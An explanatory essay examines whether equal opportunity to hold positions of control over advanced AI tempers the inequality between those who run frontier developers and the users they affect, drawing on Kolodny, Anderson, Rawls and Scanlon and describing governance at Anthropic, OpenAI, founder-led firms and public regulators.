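# Equal opportunity to hold positions of control over advanced AI

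## Why might an equal chance at office make unequal power less objectionable?

A small number of people decide how the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave and who may use them. Some are founders, directors, trustees or executives of frontier developers, the companies that train AI systems among the most capable of their time. Others are public officials who regulate those companies. Each holds a position of control, meaning a post or shareholding that lets its holder decide, block or direct the building, release or regulation of an advanced AI system. Almost no one else holds such a position, and one objection is that this sets a few people above the rest. A possible reply is that the positions are open, so that anyone able and willing could come to hold one. This reply applies an old political ideal, equality of opportunity, to a newer philosophical question about what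 is wrong with standing below another person.

### The well-served user

Suppose a freelance translator in Lisbon uses an AI system to draft her texts, answer her questions about law and medicine, and sort her job offers. A few people in California, whom she will never meet, decide which requests the system refuses, which sources it favours, what it costs, and when to withdraw the version she has learned to work with. Suppose also that they decide well. Her income rises, the answers are accurate, nobody reads her private files, and she prefers her life now to her life before.

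By two familiar standards of justice, nothing is wrong here, because her life has gone better and nobody has violated her rights. She might still worry that the people in California will decide badly next year, but suppose she also has a guarantee reliable enough to remove that worry. A few strangers still set the terms on which she works and learns about the world, while she sets none of theirs. Whether that alone gives her a complaint depends on why equality matters.

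The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson took up that question in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999), where she criticised the view that equality means compensating people for bad luck they did not choose. She imagined a State Equality Board that posts cheques to disabled, untalented and ugly people, each with a letter explaining what is so unfortunate about the recipient. The letters would be insulting even if the sums were right. Anderson argued that egalitarians should want a society whose members relate to one another as equals, with nobody ranked above or below. Philosophers call this relational equality, to distinguish it from equality in the amount of goods people have. A servant who eats as well as the lord of the house still ranks below him, while two friends can be equals despite earning very different salaries. According to a blog summary, emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality*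 (2019), Anderson distinguished hierarchies of command, standing and esteem in a later handbook chapter. The translator is near the bottom of at least the hierarchy of command.

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the Berkeley philosopher Niko Kolodny tried to say exactly what it is to stand below someone. His account centres on the claim against inferiority, which is each person's moral claim not to stand below another person in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. Wilson (2024), in a review also titled *The Pecking Order*, calls this account the most systematic answer so far.

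Power is the capacity to affect what happens to people or what they can do. The executives who could withdraw the translator's tool have power over her. People have authority when others generally follow their rules or commands, as the translator follows the developer's terms of use. Regard is favourable treatment by others, such as "respect, courtesy, and a willingness to serve interests", in Kolodny's words, quoted by Wilson. A government minister returns the chief executive's call but would not return the translator's. *Hierarchy and Anarchy*, Valliere's dissertation building on Kolodny's theory, explains that differences of regard are objectionable only when they are unmerited. It is fine to admire a good engineer more than a poor one for their engineering, but that skill does not merit taking the good engineer's interests more seriously in general.

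A person can stand below someone who has power over her, and the extreme case is bondage, the relation of slave to master. She can also stand below someone who has more power than she has over third parties, even if that person never affects her life. The extreme case of this is caste. Replying to critics in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) points out that a member of a low caste may have no single master, but everyone in a whole group is her superior. The translator can complain on both counts, because the executives have power over her and far more power over everybody else than she does.

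### Why think the complaint is real?

Kolodny argues by elimination. He starts from convictions that most people share, namely that discrimination is wrong, that corruption is objectionable, and that a state owes its subjects some special justification for ruling them. He then considers the two kinds of moral claim on which political philosophers usually rely. Claims to improvement are claims that others make our situation better when the burden on them is not too great. Claims against invasion are claims that others respect the boundaries of our bodies and, within limits, our property. If a state met every claim to improvement and used force only where defence justified it, people would still think it had something to justify. Kolodny argues that neither kind of claim explains why, but that the claim against inferiority does. Sharp (2023), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, quotes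 his remark that the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people".

The translator's case has the same structure, with a company in place of the state. Kolodny built the argument chiefly for governments, though Wilson thinks it also applies to firms. Extending it from a firm's employees to its users is a further step, but it seems a short one. As Icardi (2025) explains in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, people in a relation of inferiority must either interact or belong to a common society, and the executives' decisions affect the translator every working day. The relation must also hold between human beings, so her complaint is about the people who run the company. Neither the company as a legal person nor the AI system can be her superior in Kolodny's sense.

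Republican political theorists reach a similar verdict from the idea of freedom, which they define as having no master. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, recalls the Roman idea that someone with a master is unfree, however much latitude the master gives. By that standard, good service makes no difference, because it lasts only as long as the executives wish. Kolodny thinks the standard is too demanding, since almost anyone could interfere with almost anyone else. On Icardi's reading, Kolodny counts only power that somebody exercises, so a gentle giant who exiles himself to a hill to avoid harming the villagers is not their superior. The disagreement matters little for the translator, because the executives exercise their power over her whenever they change a rule.

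Some philosophers doubt that any complaint about inferiority remains. Sharp finds Kolodny's argument about the state compelling, but he asks which human interest a claim against inferiority protects. Claims to improvement rest on recognisable interests, such as the interest in a flourishing life, but Kolodny identifies none behind this one, and Sharp suspects that many readers will stay unconvinced without it. *Democracy and Social Equality*, an essay in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, goes further and argues that inequalities of power are at most contingently connected with social inequality and do not themselves amount to it. Anyone persuaded of that will deny that the translator is the executives' inferior merely because they have power and she does not. On this view she may have some other complaint, but there is no inferiority for the openness of their positions to excuse.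 The reply that those positions are open matters to people who agree with Kolodny that such inferiority exists.

### Tempering factors

People who find unequal power objectionable need to explain why most inequalities of power trouble nobody. Kolodny explains this by saying that ordinary life is full of tempering factors, features of an unequal relationship that make it count less, or not at all, as an objectionable relation of inferiority. He divides them into primary and secondary factors. Valliere lists six primary factors, which mostly limit how far the inequality extends. The teacher and the flight attendant in the everyday cases below are among the stock examples in this literature.

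| Primary factor | What tempers the inequality | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic character | It passes, and no lasting structure stands behind it | A bystander orders people back from a car accident |
| Context limitation | It holds only at certain times and places | A flight attendant gives passengers instructions during a flight |
| Content limitation | The superior may command only certain things | A teacher sets a pupil's homework but cannot choose the pupil's religion |
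| Escapability | The inferior can leave at little cost | A singer quits a choir because she dislikes the conductor |
| Downward equalization | People who are equals at a higher level control the inequality below | A club secretary enforces the rules, and a meeting of all members can overrule the secretary |
| Egalitarian relationship | The two people are equals in some other recognised relation | Passenger and attendant are fellow citizens once they leave the plane |

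Valliere reports that the factors can add up until they cross a threshold beyond which no complaint remains. A single factor may not be enough. The brevity of street violence, for example, does not excuse it.

The factors on the list weaken the translator's objection to the developer's power, though less than they weaken an airline passenger's. The power is limited in content, since nobody in California can tell her whom to marry or how to vote. But it is long-lasting and affects every job she does and most of the questions she asks. She can leave for a rival system, but another handful of executives sets the rules there. Kolodny, citing Karl Marx, makes this point about employment: a worker may be free to quit any particular employer and still have to work for some member of the employing class. Fellow citizenship helps the translator little, because she votes in Portugal and the executives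 vote in the United States. Her vote affects them only through whatever European law applies to their company.

Limiting some inequalities of power in these ways would defeat their purpose. A state could hardly function as a state if people could leave at will or if it governed only part of the time. In such cases, secondary factors leave the power in place but change the terms on which anyone holds it. Sharp calls some of these factors vertical, because they concern the relation between officials and the people under them, and others horizontal, because they preserve equality among citizens.

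Three vertical factors matter most here. Under Impersonal Justification, an office exists for reasons that do not depend on who holds it. Valliere adds that the office must serve those reasons better than any alternative without a similar inequality. Under Least Discretion, the holder has no more discretion than those reasons justify. Under Equal Influence, the people subject to the office have an equal opportunity to affect how its holder uses it. A driving examiner's job illustrates all three. She can keep an eighteen-year-old off the roads, and he can do nothing comparable to her. But her job exists because bad drivers kill people, a standard form leaves her little discretion, and they have equal votes for the legislature that sets the test.

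An equal chance to become an examiner is not part of that explanation, and an equal chance at office is not among the tempering factors that Sharp, Wilson and Valliere attribute to Kolodny. He uses the claim against inferiority to explain certain shared convictions, including the one in favor of equality of opportunity. But if people object to unfair exclusion from a post because it sets some of them below others, it does not follow that a fair competition excuses the winner's power. Valliere reports that Kolodny does describe escapability as a kind of equality of opportunity, but that he means an opportunity to leave the unequal relation altogether, not to end up on top of it. The idea that a fair chance of reaching the top also tempers the inequality is therefore an addition to Kolodny's theory and needs its own argument.

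### Open to everyone, in two senses

How good the idea is depends on what "open" means, and philosophers use "equality of opportunity" in several senses. Formal equality of opportunity, expressed in the slogan "careers open to talents", holds when everyone may apply for a position and selectors judge applicants only on qualifications relevant to the work. The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* places judging by qualifications under a separate, "meritocratic" conception and uses "formal" for a family of weaker ideas. The weakest requires only that no law or threat keeps anybody out. Slightly stronger versions also require that people can find out about the competition, and rule out nepotism and discrimination by race, sex or religion.

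The political philosopher John Rawls thought that even the meritocratic version was too weak. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he proposed fair equality of opportunity, under which people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects of success, whatever their social background. Although a company can meet the formal standard through its own hiring, it cannot meet Rawls's standard alone, because people's prospects depend on schools, family money and much else that affects them before they apply.

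The two standards can give very different results. Suppose 1,000 young people all have the talent to help run a frontier developer and are willing to put in the work. One hundred come from rich families. The qualification that selectors rightly look for takes years of study and badly paid research in an expensive city. Eighty of the 100 from rich families get it, as do 90 of the other 900. That leaves 170 qualified applicants for 17 posts. The selectors advertise every post and ignore family background. Since the applicants are equally good, each has a one in ten chance. On average, eight posts go to people from rich families and nine to the others.

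No applicant has grounds for complaint against the selectors, so formal equality of opportunity holds. But at the start, a talented and willing child of a rich family had an 8 per cent chance of a post (8 out of 100), while an equally talented and willing child of any other family had a 1 per cent chance (9 out of 900). Fair equality of opportunity would give all 1,000 the same 1.7 per cent chance, and about 15 of the 17 posts would then go, on average, to the larger group.

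Even under the fair standard, 983 of the 1,000 end up without a post, and so does everyone who never had the talent or the wish for that kind of work. Rawls's condition equalises prospects only among people of equal talent and willingness, so a gifted programmer can still have better prospects than a person who struggles with arithmetic. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described this limit by distinguishing opportunity from access. Everyone may have an equal opportunity to become a professional athlete, in the sense that no rule stands in the way, even though many people's bodies put the career out of reach. The claim that "anyone able and willing" could hold a position of control is about opportunity in this sense, and the word "able" excludes many people.

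### Holding power and influencing its holders

An equal chance to hold power differs from an equal chance to influence the people who hold it, though both are called equal opportunity. Only the second is on Kolodny's list, where he calls it Equal Influence. He defines it as each person subject to a superior power having as much opportunity as any other for informed and autonomous influence over its use, whether or not she could ever hold office herself.

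Real institutions have offered people a chance at office without a vote, or the reverse. Imperial China chose officials by competitive examinations that most men could enter, but the people those officials governed had no vote on what they did. In the United States, a naturalised citizen has the same vote for president as anyone else in the same state but can never become president, because the constitution reserves the post for citizens by birth. Someone who cares about both opportunities will find fault with both systems.

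Influence in this sense also requires more than a say in who holds office. In Wilson's account, Kolodny requires that citizens, acting together as equals, be able to choose their highest officials, constrain or overrule those officials' decisions, and give them directives that they in fact follow. Sharp raises the worry that the first kind of control is not enough alone, since a million bondsmen who vote on their next master are still bondsmen. He answers on Kolodny's behalf that influence must continue through regular elections and be combined with impersonal reasons for the office and tight limits on discretion.

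Applied to AI, the distinction separates two reforms that might otherwise look alike, changing who can come to hold a position of control and changing how far the people in those positions have to listen to anyone else. A frontier developer could recruit its executives and directors with perfect fairness from every country, and the translator in Lisbon would have the same say over its rules as before. Or it could keep choosing its directors from a small circle of friends while giving all its users a binding vote on what the system refuses to do.

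### The openness reply

The reply that positions are open concerns the chance to hold power. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. People in positions of control over advanced AI have greater power and authority than the people outside those positions whose lives the systems affect.
2. The people outside have a claim against inferiority, and so a complaint, unless tempering factors weaken or remove it.
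3. If everyone has an equal opportunity to hold a superior position, that fact is itself a tempering factor.
4. Everyone has an equal opportunity to hold positions of control over advanced AI.
5. Therefore the inequality between those who hold these positions and those who do not counts less, or not at all, as an objectionable relation of inferiority.

The moral argument depends on Premise 3, and the strongest consideration in its favour is the contrast with caste. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* described the ideal as opposed to caste hierarchy but not to hierarchy as such. In a caste society, birth fixes a person's place, and everyone can see from the start who will give orders and who will take them. Where posts are open, the translator isn't marked out as someone who takes orders. She just happens not to hold the post, and under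 a fair system the chief executive might have been the one in Lisbon waiting for the next version. Also, if the executives won their posts by being good at the work, some of the esteem they enjoy is merited, and nobody has grounds to complain about merited esteem. However, filling a post through fair competition does not reduce the power that comes with it.

Premise 4 is a factual claim about hiring, appointment, founding and share ownership. Someone could accept it and reject premise 3, or accept premise 3, that an equal chance would temper the inequality, but deny that anything like an equal chance exists. A defender could also conclude either that openness removes the complaint or only that it counts for something alongside other factors, such as users' freedom to switch systems or public regulation. The first conclusion requires a much stronger version of premise 3. Since Kolodny's factors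 accumulate, the second could be true even if the first is false.

The argument works only if "equal opportunity" means the same thing in premises 3 and 4. On the formal reading, premise 4 is most plausible, because a company need only advertise its posts and judge applicants on their qualifications. But premise 3 is then weak. In the example of the 17 posts, the selectors did nothing wrong, yet a child's family still made an eightfold difference to her prospects, which is close to what people dislike about caste. On Rawls's reading, premise 3 is stronger, but premise 4 becomes a claim about the whole path from childhood to the boardroom. A defender who uses Rawls's reading to argue for premise 3, but supports premise 4 by showing that posts are publicly advertised, has not shown that the conclusion follows.

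## Which positions carry control over advanced AI, and who appoints people to them?

Premise 4 of the openness reply is that everyone has an equal opportunity to hold positions of control. This is hard to judge without knowing what the positions are. Some are jobs that a company advertises, while others were created with the company and are held by people nobody chose.

A new AI model depends on a series of decisions. Someone commits the money and computing power to train it. Someone writes the rules it should follow, including which requests it should refuse. Someone judges whether it is safe enough to release, and someone else may have the authority to stop the release. Other people appoint these decision-makers and can remove them, and officials outside the company can test the model or restrict its sale. People reach these positions by founding a company, applying for a job, being appointed,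 being elected, or being co-opted, which means that a body's current members choose them.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, but buying them gives the public little say over who runs the company. According to the prospectus for the listing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors, four of the seven, through a special class of stock that has no economic value. The seven co-founders decide the other three seats because they hold 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote.

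The trust has five seats. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four people who held one in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, head of the think tank Center for a New American Security
- Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve
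- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

The trust's fifth seat was empty because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had given it up in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He went straight from the trust into management, from which trustees are supposed to be independent.

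Nobody outside the company and the trust has a formal part in choosing trustees. The company's board picked the first five after a year of searching and interviewing, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the arrangement in 2023. They were to serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Only Shah remains from that group. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment, it added that the trustees choose new members "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company also has a say in who oversees it. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that relying on five selected individuals is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He also thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could either help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the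 trustees' independence.

Until recently, outsiders could not read the trust's rules. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), Bilanz's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust's terms as undisclosed four days before the filing. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic then published the trust agreement as an exhibit to the prospectus. Even some weak versions of formal equality of opportunity require that people can find out about a competition, but there was no public competition in the trust's first three years.

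Trustees also influence decisions about models only indirectly. They elect directors, who select and oversee the chief executive, who runs the company. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, and that trustees would mainly deal with long-range matters such as catastrophic risk. Trustees do get advance notice of some major actions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model, and presumes the notice is meant to let the trust act through its directors.

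The trust's majority on Anthropic's board, four of seven directors, depends on the trustees keeping its seats filled. When Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust had become a majority. But one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former Microsoft finance chief Christopher Liddell) and three others (Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs the board; and the investor Yasmin Razavi). Under the company charter that loops examined shortly before the listing, the chief executive broke ties. For several months, Dario Amodei and the other two directors could therefore have outvoted all of the trust's directors, because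 the trustees had not filled Kreps's seat.

Anthropic's employees may also get a vote on one of the trust's four seats, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying TechCrunch's reporting. When the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a staff vote.

Who decides whether to release a dangerous model is harder to establish. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that the board make this decision. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, takes the filing to show who can pause a release, but worries about whether that authority would survive a missed revenue target. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in October 2024, was more definite.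 It gave the final judgement to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Co-founders held both posts. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that the trust will run it only once enough of them have left.

### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gives even more formal power to a separate body, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public mission alongside profit. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation owns 26 per cent of the shares but can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's directors choose their own new colleagues, so the top positions are again filled by co-option.

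Before a release, an internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. That decision stands unless the foundation's Safety and Security Committee intervenes. The committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

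The committee's explicit authority to stop a frontier model, one of the clearest such powers, comes from a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's elected attorney general. The committee has this authority partly because the attorney general could have objected to OpenAI's restructuring, though the committee members who would use it are not elected.

The foundation's independence from the company it controls is open to doubt, because many people sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thought the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants. OpenAI has reduced the overlap a little. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano,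 who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. Christiano had been one of Anthropic's five original trustees, which suggests that the foundation's board and Anthropic's trust have drawn from a small pool of people.

### The crisis of November 2023

Such a structure was tested in 2023, before OpenAI adopted its current one. The non-profit's board controlled the business and had undisputed authority to dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November it dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors.

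According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Four days after his dismissal, he was on his way back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. The directors' motives remain in dispute. Gioino cites reports that safety concerns played a part, but an independent review commissioned by OpenAI later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than safety concerns.

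OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman, but it could not make anyone keep working there without him, and a frontier developer that loses its researchers leaves its board little to govern. The employees had no right to choose the chief executive, but because they had jobs waiting elsewhere and acted together, they could in effect decide who held the post. A list of posts would miss this power because no single researcher had it.

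Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, two Harvard legal scholars whose work Gioino describes, compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the Israeli licensee's licence. The next year Unilever overrode them and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Fried thinks OpenAI's directors likewise achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed and the directors and researchers most concerned with safety left.

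Fried argues that the directors of the new foundation are hardly more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023. He doesn't expect them to do anything rash soon, but he thinks a structure has to work for decades, including under less agreeable successors. Gioino writes that Altman selected the current board himself. That seems too simple an account of how the board began, because its first three members were chosen in a negotiation in which Altman gave up his own seat, which he did not regain until March 2024. Still, any director who considers dismissing him now will remember how the 2023 attempt ended.

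When Fried and Reiter wrote, before Anthropic's listing, a large enough majority of investors could end the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove its directors. Fried thinks this makes the arrangement workable, because he expects trustees to back off when investors object strongly. Mowshowitz reads the later prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Suppliers also have leverage. Rijo found in the published contracts that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, and a company that needs such money for computing power may hesitate to delay a product. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier LessWrong post, used OpenAI's case to warn that the real distribution of power in an AI company may not match the one on paper.

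Fried and Reiter's evidence comes from only three companies, and Anthropic's arrangement has not yet faced a comparable crisis. Still, the OpenAI episode complicates the openness reply. Opening a board seat to everyone gives the winner real control only if the board can enforce its decisions, and much of the effective power may belong to a founder whose position nobody else can compete for.

### Companies whose founders hold the votes

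At several other developers, no trust or foundation limits the founders' control. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, which lets them decide who sits on the board. Few people rise to the top of such a company from an ordinary job, but Sundar Pichai joined Google as an employee in 2004 and became its chief executive in 2015. Demis Hassabis, who leads the company's AI research, joined in 2014 when Google bought DeepMind, a laboratory he had co-founded.

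Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chair and chief executive, has a majority of its shareholder votes, so other shareholders cannot elect a director against his wishes. In 2025 he put Alexandr Wang in charge of Meta's AI work as part of a deal in which Meta invested about $14 billion in Wang's company, Scale AI. Elon Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, which he founded and leads, and where he controls most of the votes. Early in 2026 SpaceX absorbed xAI, the AI developer Musk had founded three years before.

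Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, one of the leading Chinese AI developers, in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded. He still runs DeepSeek. But Chinese developers must register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public, so officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China can keep a model off the market. The Communist Party and the government appoint that agency's leaders. China has no contested national elections through which citizens could influence these appointments, and citizens cannot compete openly for the posts.

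In all four companies, the person in the most powerful position got it by founding a firm. Anyone may found a company, so the position was open in that limited sense, but nobody can now apply for the votes Zuckerberg holds.

### The jobs that companies advertise

Frontier developers do advertise many jobs, and some of these also carry control. The translator in Lisbon wanted to know who decides which requests her system refuses. Employees largely decide this by writing documents that guide the model's behavior. Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes how the model should behave and why. Amanda Askell, a philosopher on its staff, led the writing of the version that appeared in January 2026. OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec. Other employees run the tests that release decisions depend on, or sit on groups that advise the chief executive.

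These people often have great influence, because a sentence they draft can affect millions of conversations. They are hired, and both companies regularly list research and policy jobs on public careers pages. But a manager can reassign them and the executives can reject what they write, so their share of control lasts only as long as the people above them agree.

### Public bodies and the new auditors

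Governments fill their posts under different rules, and most of their AI bodies have less direct power than the companies they examine. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested models under agreements with developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. The president nominates the institute's director and the Senate votes on the nominee, but the department's leaders can choose the centre's head without a Senate vote. Federal agencies usually advertise staff posts and mostly restrict them to US citizens, though they can hire some specialists directly or borrow them from other organisations.

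Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and likewise has no general legal power to stop a release. Its access to unreleased models depends on the developers' cooperation. A 2010 law brings its staff hiring close to the formal standard of equal opportunity by requiring the civil service to appoint people on merit after fair and open competition, with some exceptions. Ministers have more freedom in filling the most prominent roles, and in 2023 they appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce that became the institute.

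The European Commission has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, fine the developer and, in serious cases, order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market. The Commission appoints the office's head. Permanent officials normally enter the Commission through open competitions for EU citizens, and the AI Office has advertised temporary contracts for technical and legal specialists. In 2025 the Commission invited applications for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, who can alert the office when a model appears to pose a risk across the EU.

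The translator comes closest to having both kinds of equal opportunity with this body, out of all those with formal power over her system. As a Portuguese citizen, she may enter the competitions, and she votes for the European Parliament, which must approve the commissioners national governments propose. She would still need qualifications in law or computing to get a technical post.

More of these positions are about to appear in the United States. In September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Under this plan each company hires its own auditor.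 Because the commitments are voluntary, an auditor who finds a serious fault has no legal power under the accord to keep a model off the market.

Across these institutions, people in posts open to applicants tend to answer to somebody more powerful. The European Commission's staff are a partial exception, since they answer to commissioners but can help force a company to withdraw its product.

| Position | What the holder can do | Route of entry | Is the post advertised? |
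|---|---|---|---|
| Founder with controlling votes, as at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX | Elect directors and direct the company | Founding the company | No |
| Anthropic trustee | Elect and remove four of seven directors, jointly with the other trustees | Co-option, in consultation with the company | No open call announced |
| Anthropic director | Select and oversee the chief executive, with the rest of the board | Election by the trust for four seats, and by a founder-controlled shareholder vote for three | No open call announced |
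| OpenAI Foundation director | Appoint and remove every director of the company, with the rest of the foundation's board | Co-option | No open call announced |
| Member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Halt a release, with the rest of the committee | Appointment within the foundation | No open call announced |
| Chief executive of a frontier developer | Commit resources to training and, at OpenAI, approve releases | Founding the company, or appointment by its board | Rarely |
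| Employee who drafts a model's rules or tests its safety | Shape what the model refuses and what executives know about its risks | Hiring | Often |
| Safety staff and auditors under the White House accord | Check the company's internal controls | Hiring or contract, at the company's choice | Staff jobs may be; nothing in the reported terms requires an open call for auditors |
| President, legislator or state attorney general in the United States | Make or enforce law, or bargain over a company's structure | Election | Candidacy is open to those who meet the legal requirements |
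| Head of a public AI body | Direct testing or, in the EU, enforcement | Appointment by ministers or senior officials | Sometimes |
| Staff member of a public AI body | Test models or, in the EU, investigate developers | Hiring, often by open competition | Usually |

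## Does a fair chance to hold power answer the complaint of those who never get it?

Few companies advertise the positions that carry the most control over advanced AI. Suppose they all did, so that OpenAI's foundation published an open call for its Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic did the same for its trust. Suppose also that selectors judged applicants only on relevant ability, and that schools everywhere were good enough that a child's family no longer affected her prospects. The factual premise of the openness reply, that everyone has an equal opportunity to hold these positions, would then be true. The translator in Lisbon would either never apply or apply and lose, and a few strangers would go on deciding what her system refuses to do. The reply's moral premise, that the fairness of the contest gives her less to complain about, would still need testing.

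### An office and not a rank

The best argument for that premise starts from what makes a low rank bad. In *Power and Equality*, Daniel Viehoff (2019) compares two societies. In one, doctors on duty may park where others may not and can use a flashing light to make other drivers give way. In the other, lords have nearly identical privileges for their carriages, yet only the lords seem to be everyone's superiors. Viehoff thinks this is because the two societies justify the privileges differently. Doctors have them because everyone's interests, counted equally, are better served if doctors arrive quickly, while lords have them because their society thinks lords matter more.

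The kind of rank that separates lords from servants also stays with people outside work. Strangers treat a servant as a servant even when he is between masters, whereas people in a bar treat an off-duty doctor like any other customer.

Opening a post to everyone makes it more like the doctor's privilege. It rules out caste and implies that the holder is just someone who can do a particular job and will stop doing it when the term ends, not a superior kind of person. The translator can then see a committee seat as an office that somebody had to fill rather than a rank. That is harder to believe when the post is closed. If directors choose new directors from among people they know, an outsider may reasonably suspect that they think outsiders are the wrong sort. These beliefs matter because, on Viehoff's account, the justification a society accepts for an unequal power helps determine whether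 a status hierarchy exists at all.

Many egalitarians accept some hierarchies on roughly these grounds. In *Equality and Hierarchy*, Jonathan Wolff describes what he calls the liberal theory of hierarchy, under which higher positions are acceptable if society needs them, people compete for them fairly and openly, and the winners do the work well. He notes that senior professors defend this theory to him much more often than junior lecturers do. Positions of control over AI could plausibly meet the first condition, because somebody has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release, and polling users who have not seen the test results would be a poor way to decide.

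### Scanlon's test, applied to one seat

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon worked out these conditions in more detail in *Equality of Opportunity: A Normative Anatomy*, a lecture he gave in Oxford in 2013. He imagines a person who objects that others have more than she does. A satisfactory answer has to make three claims:

1. The institution that produces the inequality is justified.
2. The process that gave the advantage to others was fair.
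3. Nobody wronged her in a way that explains why she lacked the qualifications.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a good test, because it can halt the release of a model that the company's executives want to sell. The case for such a committee is that a company under commercial pressure may take risks with other people's safety. The translator benefits if the committee stops a dangerous model. But that benefit has to be weighed against the drawbacks of giving a few people this power, and it justifies only as much power as they need to stop dangerous models. It would not justify letting committee members decide which political opinions a model may express. A defender would also have to explain why a private body should hold the veto when a public regulator could hold it and answer to voters.

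The company also cannot settle the matter by declaring what the committee is for. Scanlon discusses a law school in the 1940s that rejects black applicants on the ground that its purpose is to supply lawyers to the state's economy and no firm will hire black lawyers. He replies that the inequality is justified only if the institution's aims really do justify it, whatever the institution thinks of them.

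If the seats exist because people who can judge evidence about risk make everyone safer, then fair selection requires selectors to look for that ability. Scanlon stresses that "merit" means no more than this. Selectors choose talented people only because the work then goes better, not because they deserve the post as a prize.

OpenAI's foundation has not announced an open call for these seats, although the people it appoints may be excellent. Scanlon considers a similar case, in which many candidates are equally qualified and everyone chosen is a friend of people in power. Capable people fill the posts, but the selectors cannot tell the other candidates that they would have done the job less well. Scanlon suspects that people may have a separate claim to fair treatment here, but he is not sure what it requires. The imagined open call would answer this complaint.

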